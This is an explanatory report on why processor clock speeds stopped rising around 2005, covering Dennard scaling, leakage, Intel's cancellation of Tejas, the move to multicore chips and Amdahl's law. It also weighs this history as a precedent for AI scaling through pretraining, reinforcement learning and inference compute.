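# The End of Dennard Scaling and the Turn to Multicore Chips as a Precedent for AI Scaling

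## Chip scaling and AI scaling in outline

For about thirty years, each new generation of computer processors had more transistors and ran at a higher clock speed. Around 2005, clock speeds stopped rising, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Manufacturers used the additional ones to build multicore chips, which contain several complete processors. AI developers have also moved much of their effort from one way of improving their systems to others, so writers on artificial intelligence now cite this episode as a precedent, though they draw opposite lessons from it.

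Writers usually illustrate the turn to multicore chips with a single chart. Hatfield (2019), in *Supercomputer trend data*, credits the original data to six researchers, including M. Horowitz and K. Olukotun; Karl Rupp later extended the series. One version, *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), plots five quantities for processors from 1971 to 2019: transistors, single-thread performance, clock frequency, thermal design power (roughly, the heat the cooling system has to remove) and the number of cores. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Transistor counts follow a straight line throughout. Clock speed rises for decades, then levels off at a few gigahertz at about the point where the number of cores begins to rise from one. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp found that AMD's Epyc, then the largest processor, with 19 billion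 transistors, was still on the exponential line.

Optimists about AI cite transistor counts, which kept growing after clock speeds levelled off. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, argued in December 2024 that anyone who judged processors by clock speed would have missed all the progress since the 2000s, and that people debating AI were making the same mistake. Pessimists emphasize that clock speed had risen exponentially for decades and then stopped doing so within a few years.

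### Transistors, clocks and two laws

A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on and off, and a processor computes by switching very many of them in step. Its clock speed is the number of these steps, or cycles, per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. A core is one complete processor. Single-thread performance is how fast one core runs a program not split into parallel parts, and it depends on the clock speed and on how much the core does in each cycle. According to Tuomi's 2002 critical history, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Intel's 8088 needed about 12 cycles for an average instruction, while processors at the time of writing could complete three or more instructions in one cycle.

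Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, first put the doubling time at one year, in 1965, and revised it to two in 1975. Tuomi points out that Moore also changed which chips he was counting, from those with the lowest manufacturing cost per component in the 1965 article to the most complex that anyone could make in the 1975 paper. Tuomi concludes that the law "never was valid", and his figures show that the doubling time varied widely. Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, then every 54 during the early Pentium years. But the count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is about 14 doublings in 29 years. The law's two-year doubling time was therefore accurate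 as an average over the whole period, though not as a prediction for shorter stretches of it.

Moore's law is about how many transistors fit on a chip. Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, is a separate rule about how fast those transistors can run without overheating the chip. When engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together, it runs faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant.

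While Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held, chip buyers had no reason to distinguish them. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic for one generation of chips. Designers had twice as many transistors and used them to do about 1.4 times as much work in each cycle. The energy for each switching event fell by a factor of 2.8, just enough to run twice the transistors at 1.4 times the clock speed on the same power. Together, the two gains of 1.4 doubled performance. In later generations the energy per event only halved, so running twice the transistors at the old clock speed used the whole power budget. Designers put the extra transistors into a second core.

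"Twice the transistors" became "twice as fast" in ordinary speech. According to Tuomi, people began to describe Moore's law in the 1980s as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, around 1990 as a doubling of processor power, and later in that decade as a doubling of computing power at a fixed price. Moore disowned the 18-month figure ("I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years"). It is usually credited to David House, an Intel executive, who estimated in 1975 that more transistors and faster ones would together double performance in about a year and a half. Tuomi doubts that clock speed can explain the number, since people were already quoting it in the 1980s, when the clock speeds of desktop computers on sale were rising slowly. But House was making a forecast, so the slow rise in the following decade is better evidence that the forecast was inaccurate than that the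 number came from somewhere else. Tuomi has a case that it was inaccurate, because the number of instructions Intel's processors executed per second doubled only every three years or a little more in the 1970s and 1980s. However, his data stop in 1995, just as clock speeds began their steepest climb.

People who mistook Moore's law for a claim about chip speed thought it had failed around 2005, but it continued to hold for transistor counts.

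### What AI developers scale

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and produces text. Its developers can improve it by increasing several quantities, each of which is called an axis of scaling.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and programming because they help it predict. To use more compute in pretraining, a developer builds a larger model, trains it on more text, or does both. In the standard design, the model uses every parameter to process each token, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text roughly quadruples the computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pretraining compute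 grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, which compounds to a factor of more than 600.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters that went into it. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and measured how well each predicted text that it had not seen. The error fell as a power law in each quantity, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. In its simplest form the curve for compute is

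$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The exponent decides what progress costs. Suppose that $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* likens AI scaling laws to Moore's law in that both combine an observation with a prediction. They differ in that Moore's law relates transistor counts to time, while a scaling law relates error to an input that somebody has to pay for. A scaling law can therefore still hold after progress stops, if nobody has the money or the text for the next tenfold increase. Ord made this point about pretraining in early 2025, saying that the curves might still hold but developers might be unable to move along them at the old pace.

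Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later in training and rewards the model for outputs that a person or program judges correct or good. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes out many attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the lines of reasoning that succeeded more likely. Using more compute at this stage means training on more problems, with more attempts at each or longer attempts. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart, which Ord reproduces, showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose with the compute used in this stage.

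Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it runs. A user, or the company that runs the model, can let it reason at length before it answers, or have it make many attempts in parallel and keep the best. In Ord's example, a deep mathematical problem gets 1,000 times the usual amount of compute, while an easy question gets only the usual amount. Pretraining doesn't allow this choice, because a model that is ten times as expensive to run is that expensive for every question. Inference is also paid for with each use, while pretraining is paid for once. NVIDIA's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI* calls scaling inference compute "test-time scaling" and counts it as a third scaling law beside pretraining and post-training. NVIDIA sells the chips used for all three.

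The axes overlap because a model in RL training has to generate attempts before they can be scored. This overlap can be large. According to Ord, one round of training for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took 25,000 games between two copies of the model, each of which ran the network thousands of times to search for good moves. In this report, "inference compute" means only the compute that a finished model uses.

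### Paradigms and trajectories

Whether a change of axis is a detour or an ending depends on what one thinks has to stay the same. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi distinguishes two terms that help here. A technological paradigm is a shared model of which problems to solve in a technology, and by what principles and materials. A trajectory is the direction in which the technology improves within one paradigm. Dosi took the idea from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms but, according to the STEPS Centre's summary of the paper, admitted that the likeness between science and technology may be tenuous.

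Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, illustrate a change of paradigm with the move from vacuum valves to solid-state components. The new materials changed what counted as an improvement. Engineers who worked on valves tried to reduce heat loss, improve the vacuum, and make the devices smaller and more reliable. With transistors, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturization far more. Dosi and Nelson treat Moore's law, by contrast, as an archetypal trajectory. They call all progress along a trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a new paradigm.

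Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe a trajectory as regular change in a product's basic characteristics, such as an aircraft's speed, range and take-off weight. They expect the regularity to break when the underlying knowledge changes radically. The clock-speed stall doesn't fit this account well, because a basic characteristic of processors stopped improving while the chips were still silicon and engineers were still shrinking transistors. Dosi and Nelson, writing four years after the stall, say that the trajectory of chip density, computing speed and cost had persisted, and do not discuss clock speed.

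Dosi's concepts allow one technology to follow more than one path, as civil and military aircraft have done, so a technology can change direction without being replaced. The same test can be used for chips and AI: a trajectory bends when its leading performance measure changes, and a paradigm ends when its principles and materials are replaced. This is cruder than Dosi's own scheme, in which new measures mostly arrive with new paradigms, but it separates two kinds of change that are both called an "end". By this test, the valve paradigm ended. The turn to multicore chips was a bend, because core count replaced clock speed as the number that makers improved and advertised, while the silicon transistor stayed. In AI, a move from pretraining to RL and inference compute would also be a bend as long as developers still train and run large neural networks. Ord, like many people in the field, calls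 each way of scaling a "paradigm", but in Dosi's terms they are closer to trajectories.

A bend can still do harm, because progress in the new direction may be slower, cost more, or help fewer users. Dosi and Nelson also warn that extending a trajectory forward gives engineers a rough picture of what is coming but no reliable estimate of when it will come or what it will cost.

### What an argument from precedent needs

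To argue from chips to AI, a writer needs to describe correctly what happened to chips, match features of chip scaling with features of AI scaling, and give a reason to expect the matched features to behave alike.

The account is harder to agree on than the chart suggests, because it depends on the measure used. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of a browser tab that runs on one thread and loads no faster however many cores the chip has. People who care mainly about such programs will describe the years after 2005 as slow. But Rupp noted in an earlier edition of the chart that single-thread performance had kept rising slowly.

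The most obvious mapping, which fits only loosely, pairs clock speed with pretraining compute, and extra cores with RL and inference compute. Clock speed is a property of the finished chip that the customer gets, while pretraining compute is a resource the developer uses to make the model. Clock speed could instead be paired with the lower error that pretraining produces. The choice affects what would count as a stall. Pretraining has stalled under the first pairing if developers stop increasing the compute, and under the second if they increase it and the models hardly improve.

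One possible reason to expect AI scaling to behave like chip scaling is that, in both, the new way of adding compute helps some tasks more than others. Extra cores help programs that divide into parallel parts, and extra inference compute, Ord argues, helps most with tasks whose answers someone can check. If this similarity goes deep, the experience of multicore chips is informative about AI even though the two stalls had different causes. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, while the explanation Ord considers for the trouble that laboratories reported with pretraining in late 2024 is a shortage of good text.

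AI runs on chips, so slower progress in chips could hold AI back even if the two histories had nothing in common. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* discusses what happens to AI if the hardware stops improving. That question is about hardware supply and needs no analogy, so none of the above applies to it.

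## Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips would have given off more heat than an ordinary computer could remove. Smaller transistors can run at a lower voltage, which for years had kept the heat manageable. By about 2004 the voltage was close to one volt, and engineers could hardly lower it further.

### Dennard's rules

Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM organised a small research group in 1970 to take advantage of expected improvements in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Finer printing would allow smaller transistors. The group's 1974 paper, available in full in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), gives rules for designing these smaller transistors and results from ones with channels about one micrometre long.

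The rules follow from the way a transistor uses power. A voltage on the transistor's gate lets current flow through a channel below it, and a thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel. To switch the transistor on, the circuit charges the gate, and to switch it off, the circuit drains the charge again. The charge that the gate holds per volt is its capacitance, $C$. If the supply voltage is $V$, one round of charging and draining turns an energy of $CV^2$ into heat. A transistor that goes through $f$ rounds a second therefore uses the power

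$$P = C\,V^2 f.$$

Most transistors in a processor don't switch in every cycle. This lowers total power but doesn't affect a comparison between generations, because the share that switches depends on the chip's logic, not on transistor size. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) makes the same assumption in its calculations.

Now suppose that a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that each length, width and thickness is about 0.7 of what it was. The gate has half its old area, which would halve the capacitance, but the thinner insulation raises the capacitance per unit of area by 1.4. The capacitance therefore falls to 0.7. Engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well, because the old voltage across thinner insulation would create a stronger electric field. The current through the transistor also falls to 0.7. The time a transistor takes to switch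 is the charge it has to move, $CV$, divided by the current. The charge has halved and the current is 0.7 of its old value, so switching takes 0.7 of the old time and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The new power per transistor is

$$P' = (0.7\,C)\,(0.7\,V)^2\,(1.4\,f) \approx 0.5\,P.$$

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon, and together they give off as much heat as before. The power density, the power turned into heat per unit of chip area, has not changed. It stays constant for any shrink factor $k$ because power per transistor falls by a factor of $k^2$ and the number of transistors per unit of area rises by the same factor.

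Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. If engineers shrink the transistor, run it 1.4 times as fast and keep the voltage the same, the smaller capacitance and the higher frequency cancel out, and each transistor uses as much power as the one it replaced.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold the current becomes very small but doesn't stop, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel anyway. This is leakage, and it depends exponentially on the threshold:

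$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto e^{-V_{\text{th}}/(n\,kT/q)}.$$

Here $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold voltage, $n$ depends on the transistor's design and is somewhat larger than 1, and $kT/q$ is a voltage set by the temperature, about 26 millivolts in a warm room. Shrinking a transistor does not change $kT/q$. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) calls this the fundamental problem and notes that Dennard had already pointed it out in the 1974 paper.

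Leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, so the last reductions add a great deal of it. At the temperature of a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*). If a transistor has a threshold of 0.3 volts, Dennard's rules reduce it to 0.21 volts in the next generation, which increases leakage about eightfold. One generation later, the threshold would be about 0.15 volts and leakage would be more than thirty times the original level.

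Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would have slowed transistors down, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues write that when the threshold is fixed, changing the supply voltage only trades energy against performance.

Chip designers deliberately accepted more leakage because a lower threshold voltage allowed a lower supply voltage, which reduced the power spent on switching. Popular accounts wrongly suggest that leakage took them by surprise. Horowitz and colleagues cite a result that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of switching power, although total power changes little near that point. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, fast chips reached that point with the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel brought to market in 2004, at a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2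 volts. Lowering the threshold and supply voltages further would have raised the total power needed for the same performance.

The insulation under the gate was also reaching a limit, because it had become so thin that current leaked through it. In the most critical places it was only five or six layers of atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report. In *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a keynote of August 2005, Intel presented a different insulating material that cut this leakage more than a hundredfold. The new material did not change $kT/q$, so the threshold voltage stayed the same.

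Reworking the example with the voltage fixed shows what this did to the heat. All the figures are multiples of the previous generation's values.

| One generation, dimensions × 0.7 | Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Transistors per unit area | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rules | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Voltage fixed, clock raised | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
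| Voltage fixed, clock held | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |

Dennard, Cai and Kumar also find the fourfold rise in power density over two generations shown in the second row. In the third row, the designer gives up all gains in clock speed and still ends up with a hotter chip. Gustavus Adolphus College's arithmetic, in which the energy per switching event halves and twice as many transistors fit the old power budget, therefore works only if the voltage also falls by about 15 per cent a generation, half the reduction Dennard's rules require.

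### The measured record

Manufacturers had never followed Dennard's rules closely. Danowitz and colleagues built CPU DB, a Stanford database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers over four decades. They report that processors ran at 5 volts until transistor features had shrunk to about 0.6 micrometres in the 1990s. Five volts was the standard for the other chips in a computer, so a processor that used a different voltage would have been incompatible with them. Voltage then fell until the 130-nanometre generation, and more slowly after that.

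How fast voltage fell in between depends on the fit. Horowitz and colleagues found in 2005 that it had fallen in direct proportion to feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre. Danowitz and colleagues, including Horowitz, found in 2012 that it had fallen only with roughly the square root of feature size, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar describe the same trend in IBM's records. Part of the difference is probably that the first fit starts at 5 volts and the later one at 3.3. Under the square-root fit, if voltage falls by only 16 per cent each generation while clock speed rises by a factor of 1.4, power density also rises by a factor of 1.4, or about fourfold over the four generations from 0.5 micrometres to 130 nanometres.

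A fixed voltage doesn't by itself stop clock speeds from rising. Chips of the 1980s stayed at 5 volts for four generations and kept getting faster. They could use more power before heat became a problem because the industry had just switched from nMOS transistors to CMOS. nMOS chips drew current even when nothing was switching, and the last large ones gave off more than 10 watts. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip, according to Horowitz and colleagues.

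Chip designers used up this reserve by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed, mainly through pipelining. A pipelined processor splits the handling of each instruction into stages, like stations on an assembly line, and works on several instructions at once. Each clock cycle must be long enough for the slowest stage, so dividing the work into more, shorter stages lets the clock run faster with the same transistors. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, while the Pentium 4 version code-named Prescott had more than 30. As a result, clock speeds roughly doubled with each generation, whereas faster transistors alone would have raised them by a factor of 1.4. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz if clock speed had only kept pace with the transistors.

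This additional clock speed raises $f$ in the power formula without lowering $C$ or $V$. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues calculate from these figures that power density should have risen 200-fold. The measured increase through 2005 was about 32-fold, close to the thirtyfold increase that Horowitz and colleagues had reported. Engineers had limited the increase with techniques such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. But the savings from these techniques had levelled off by the time Danowitz and colleagues measured them.

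Clock speeds therefore stalled for two reasons. Voltage could no longer fall, so faster transistors now produced more heat. Designers also gave up very deep pipelines, which wasted energy, and went back to doing more work in each stage. Transistors kept getting faster after 2005, but the return to shorter pipelines hid this for some years because the new designs first had to catch up with the clock speeds of the old ones. The familiar chart of clock speeds therefore exaggerates both how good the transistors were before the stall and how suddenly the underlying technology changed.

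This also explains why writers give different dates for the end of Dennard scaling. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltage reductions slow in the fastest processors at the 180-nanometre generation, around 2000. Danowitz and colleagues put the "power wall" at roughly 2005.

### Intel's reversal

In 2000 Intel, the largest chipmaker, introduced the Pentium 4, whose NetBurst design used a long pipeline meant to let clock speeds keep rising, as the press expected them to. In February 2002, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported in the New York Times on the gains chipmakers were getting from shorter transistor gates. At its developer conference that spring, Intel demonstrated a chip running at 4 GHz and spoke of "positive indications" that it could take NetBurst to "the 10 GHz space". In the autumn Paul Otellini, the company's president, showed a Pentium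 4 running at 4.7 GHz. AnandTech, a hardware review site, later compared these announcements with an early 2004 Intel presentation that described 2005 to 2010 as the era of multicore chips, and asked what had happened to the 10 GHz.

Intel launched Prescott, the first 90-nanometre Pentium 4, in February 2004, and it ran hot. Its planned successor was Tejas, which had a server counterpart called Jayhawk. On 7 May 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported that Intel was cancelling both and bringing forward its dual-core chips. *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* (R&D World) reported that the new schedule was 12 to 18 months ahead of the old one, and attributed the decision to continued trouble with high-frequency processors on the 90-nanometre process.

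Intel's spokespeople gave a different explanation at first. One denied to IT World Canada that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had played any part, and said that moving to dual-core chips made more business sense. Another, quoted by Semiconductor Digest (2004), called it "a matter of reprioritizing our resources". Soon afterwards, CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* reports, Otellini confirmed that "thermal considerations" lay behind what he called a hard right-hand turn. He said Intel would otherwise have run into a power wall, and that "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." By 17 May the New York Times was reporting that Intel had acknowledged a "thermal wall", in a story that MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes at length.

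Otellini's account is more believable because it was awkward for the company's president to admit. It also doesn't depend on the best-known evidence about Tejas, which is weak. In January 2004, AnandTech reported that an early Tejas sample drew about 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says that the sample in the photograph was a Prescott and that Intel probably never made a working Tejas. CRN put the expected power of Tejas at about 100 watts.

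Tejas and the 4 GHz Pentium 4 were different chips, although later accounts often merge the two. Intel had promised a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4 by the end of 2004. In August it delayed the chip to early 2005, and in October it canceled it, according to press reports collected in Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 GHz, well below the speed the company had demonstrated on stage two years earlier.

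The first dual-core desktop chips, Intel's Pentium D and AMD's Athlon 64 X2, arrived in 2005. Intel had hurried, and KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, a recent history of the episode, quotes the programmer Herb Sutter's remark that the company had basically just glued two Xeons together on one die. One early 2.8 GHz Pentium D had a power rating of 95 watts, compared with 84 for a single-core Prescott at the same speed. Manufacturers set these ratings for cooling design, not as exact measurements, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why the trade appealed to Intel. A buyer got a second core for little additional heat but gave up nearly a quarter of the top clock speed. The usefulness of the second core depended on the buyer's software.

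### Who saw it coming

Engineers had understood the physics for thirty years, and some had described both the problem and the alternative well before 2004. Dennard's 1974 paper identified the voltage that doesn't scale. In 1996 *The Case for a Single-Chip Multiprocessor*, by Kunle Olukotun and colleagues at Stanford, argued for using the growing number of transistors for several smaller processors instead of one large one. Shekhar Borkar, an engineer at Intel, warned in 1999 that continued scaling was pushing power density beyond manageable limits. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, gave a similar warning, and IBM was selling a dual-core server processor, the POWER4.

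So some of the warnings came from inside Intel, and the company as a whole was aware of them. Late in 2003, *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003), a front-page Wall Street Journal article with "Speed Isn't Everything" in its headline, described how Intel was staking its recovery on chips for laptops and wireless devices. But Intel's desktop plans still assumed rising clock speeds, and it would not have cancelled two major chips and moved its schedule forward by a year or more if it had planned for the change.

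The rest of the industry adjusted no faster. Chipmakers published joint targets in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 2005 edition, released a year after Intel cancelled Tejas, still had clock speeds growing by about 17 per cent a year through 2022. Only the 2007 edition reduced the long-range rate, to about 8 per cent, and added a chip's maximum power to the reasons clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation. The figures were goals rather than forecasts, which partly excuses the roadmap, but a customer who relied on them would have planned badly.

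In 1999, it was reasonable to discount warnings that heat would stop clock speeds from rising. The industry had already escaped one heat crisis, in the 1980s, by moving from nMOS to CMOS. Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, so the replacement was ready long before the industry needed it. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that for thirty years designers could count on technology to rescue projects that were missing their speed or power targets.

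In 2004, unlike in earlier cases, no comparable replacement was available. Two years later, Dennard, Cai and Kumar reviewed the candidates and found them hard to build and likely to bring only incremental gains. A well-informed observer could have checked for a replacement in 1999 or 2001. The lack of one would have been better evidence about clock speeds than the long upward trend or the list of limits engineers had already overcome, though it would not have shown which year the rise would stop.

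### A limit on affordable heat

No law of physics prevents a silicon processor from running at 5 or 8 GHz. Hobbyists have briefly run processors of the Pentium 4 family at around 8 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen. The nitrogen carries heat away quickly, and the low temperature reduces $kT/q$, to about a quarter of its room-temperature value at nitrogen's boiling point, so leakage almost disappears. Dennard, Cai and Kumar considered low-temperature operation a serious way to continue scaling, along with liquid cooling through fine grooves in the back of the chip.

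The limit of under 4 GHz applied to processors that a company could sell in an ordinary desktop computer, with a fan, at an ordinary price. Otellini's 150 watts was a judgement about what customers would tolerate, so the limit could change, and it has risen a little. Desktop processors now reach between 4 and 6 GHz, with better transistors, better cooling and buyers who accept more heat. But clock speeds have less than doubled in two decades, after previously doubling with every generation.

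Better cooling could not have sustained the rise in clock speeds. With the voltage fixed, power density doubles each generation if the clock speed keeps rising by a factor of 1.4, so a cooling system that removes four times as much heat allows only two more generations, or about four years. The next two generations need another fourfold improvement. The limit at any given moment was economic, but because of the physics, the cost of exceeding it grew exponentially.

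The power formula also shows why adding cores was the obvious alternative. To run a given chip faster, engineers usually have to raise its voltage. If voltage and clock speed rise roughly in step, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Conversely, a core that runs at 80 per cent of its former clock speed and voltage uses only about half the power ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can together do up to 1.6 times as much work.

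This trade also has a limit, because the voltage can't fall far before the transistors become very slow and small manufacturing differences between them begin to matter. But engineers had not reached that limit in 2006. Dennard and colleagues calculated that if engineers could control those differences, two more generations of shrinking with a modest cut in voltage would put four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power, each about 32 per cent faster than before. Under the 1974 scaling rules, two generations would have made each processor twice as fast.

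## What multicore chips delivered and what they did not

Replacing one core with two slower ones gives the full speedup only to a program that keeps both busy the whole time. If each core runs at 80 per cent of the old clock speed, a program that uses only one core, as most did in 2005, runs 20 per cent slower.

### The free lunch

In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), Herb Sutter, a leading figure in the development of the C++ programming language, told programmers what the turn to multicore chips would mean for them. He posted the article that December, and *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, printed it in March 2005.

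Sutter explained that for thirty years chip designers had made processors faster in three main ways. They raised the clock speed, got the chip to do more work in each cycle, and enlarged the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that saves trips to the much slower main memory. All three speed up a program whether or not its author planned for it, so old software ran faster on a new computer. Software companies had come to rely on this free lunch, expecting the next generation of processors to fix a program that was a little slow.

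A program can use a second core only if the programmer divides its work into at least two threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order, and it runs on one core at a time. According to Sutter, the vast majority of applications had only one thread, and such a program could use at most a hundredth of the 100-core chips that Intel was talking about building. Of the three old sources of speed, he expected only larger caches to keep helping existing programs much. He allowed that a second core might make a single-threaded program feel faster by running the adware and spyware that was slowing down many computers.

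Dividing a program's work among cores is difficult. If two threads change the same data in the wrong order, the result is wrong, and the error may appear only once in many runs. Sutter had seen programs pass heavy testing and run perfectly at many customers' sites, then fail when one customer installed them on a machine with more than one real processor. Other programs were correct after being rewritten to divide their work, but no faster, because their threads all had to wait for the same resource. Even a well-written program loses some time while the cores coordinate, so two 3 GHz cores deliver less performance than one 6 GHz core would.

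Programmers had known these techniques since the 1960s and mostly avoided them. According to a 2005 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, mainstream developers had been able to ignore concurrency (the use of several threads at once) for 30 years. This was sensible while clock speeds were doubling with each generation of chips. Rewriting a program for two processors could at best double its speed, and a company that did nothing would get the same speedup from its customers' next computers.

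With the free lunch over, software companies therefore had to pay for performance gains that chipmakers had previously paid for. Sutter thought a new software technology usually took at least seven years to become dependable for ordinary programmers, so even companies willing to pay would have to wait for good tools.

### Amdahl's law

Some work can't be divided because each step needs the result of the one before. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits a machine with many processors. The formula named after him follows from adding up the running time.

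Suppose that a program takes one unit of time on one core, and that a share $p$ of its work can run in parallel. The remaining share, $1-p$, has to run in sequence. With $N$ cores, the parallel part takes $p/N$, but the sequential part still takes $1-p$. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one:

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

As the number of cores grows, $p/N$ shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches $1/(1-p)$ without ever reaching it.

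If half the work is parallel, 16 cores reduce the running time to $0.5 + 0.5/16 \approx 0.53$ of the single-core time, a speed-up of 1.9. The speed-up cannot exceed 2 with any number of cores, because the sequential half takes as long as before. If 95 per cent of the work is parallel, 16 cores give a speed-up of 9.1, and the limit is 20.

| Cores | 50% parallel | 95% parallel | 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
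| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 20 | 100 |

Returns diminish quickly even when almost all of a program can run in parallel. In the 95 per cent column, quadrupling the cores from 16 to 64 raises the speed-up by only about 70 per cent. At 64 cores, the sequential 5 per cent of the work takes up more than three-quarters of the running time, during which 63 of the cores are idle.

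The speedup from a faster clock has no such limit. Doubling the clock speed halves the time for both the sequential and parallel parts, so the program runs twice as fast whatever the value of $p$, as long as memory keeps up. Clock speed could therefore serve as a single measure of a computer's performance in a way that core count can't.

The formula also shows which programs run faster when two slower cores replace one. If each new core runs at 80 per cent of the old speed, the running time is $\big((1-p) + p/2\big)/0.8$ times the original. Programs with $p$ above 0.4 therefore run faster, and those with $p$ below 0.4 run slower. A program that is half parallel runs 7 per cent faster, and one that is 95 per cent parallel runs 52 per cent faster.

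Amdahl's formula can overstate the speedup from adding cores, because it leaves out any uneven division of the parallel work and the time cores spend coordinating. It can also understate the benefit of a larger machine, since it holds the problem fixed when people may use the extra cores to solve a larger one.

### How far ordinary programs fell behind

The best-known record of the slowdown is a chart at the front of the standard textbook on processor design. It shows how fast each year's leading processors ran the SPEC integer benchmarks, a set of ordinary programs such as compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Hennessy and Patterson (2019) divided the record into five periods in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*. Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis changed two of the periods' growth rates in *Computer Architecture*, the new edition of the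 same book.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% (revised to 25%) | 3 to 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% (revised to 9%) | 20 years (revised to 8) |

With data up to 2022, the revised rate of improvement is 9 per cent a year, which is slow by historical standards but fast enough to double performance within the working life of some computers. Writers still quote the earlier figure of 3.5 per cent, which rested on only a few years of chips, as proof that processors have practically stopped improving.

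Compounding the revised rates gives a processor in 2022 about 15 times the performance of one in 2003. Had performance kept growing at 52 per cent a year, the increase would have been nearly 3,000-fold, but that comparison is too demanding because much of the earlier growth came from design improvements that chipmakers could not have repeated indefinitely. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of the new edition, attributes growth of 35 per cent a year to semiconductor technology alone. Even at that rate, performance would have increased about 300-fold over the same 19 years, 20 times the actual increase.

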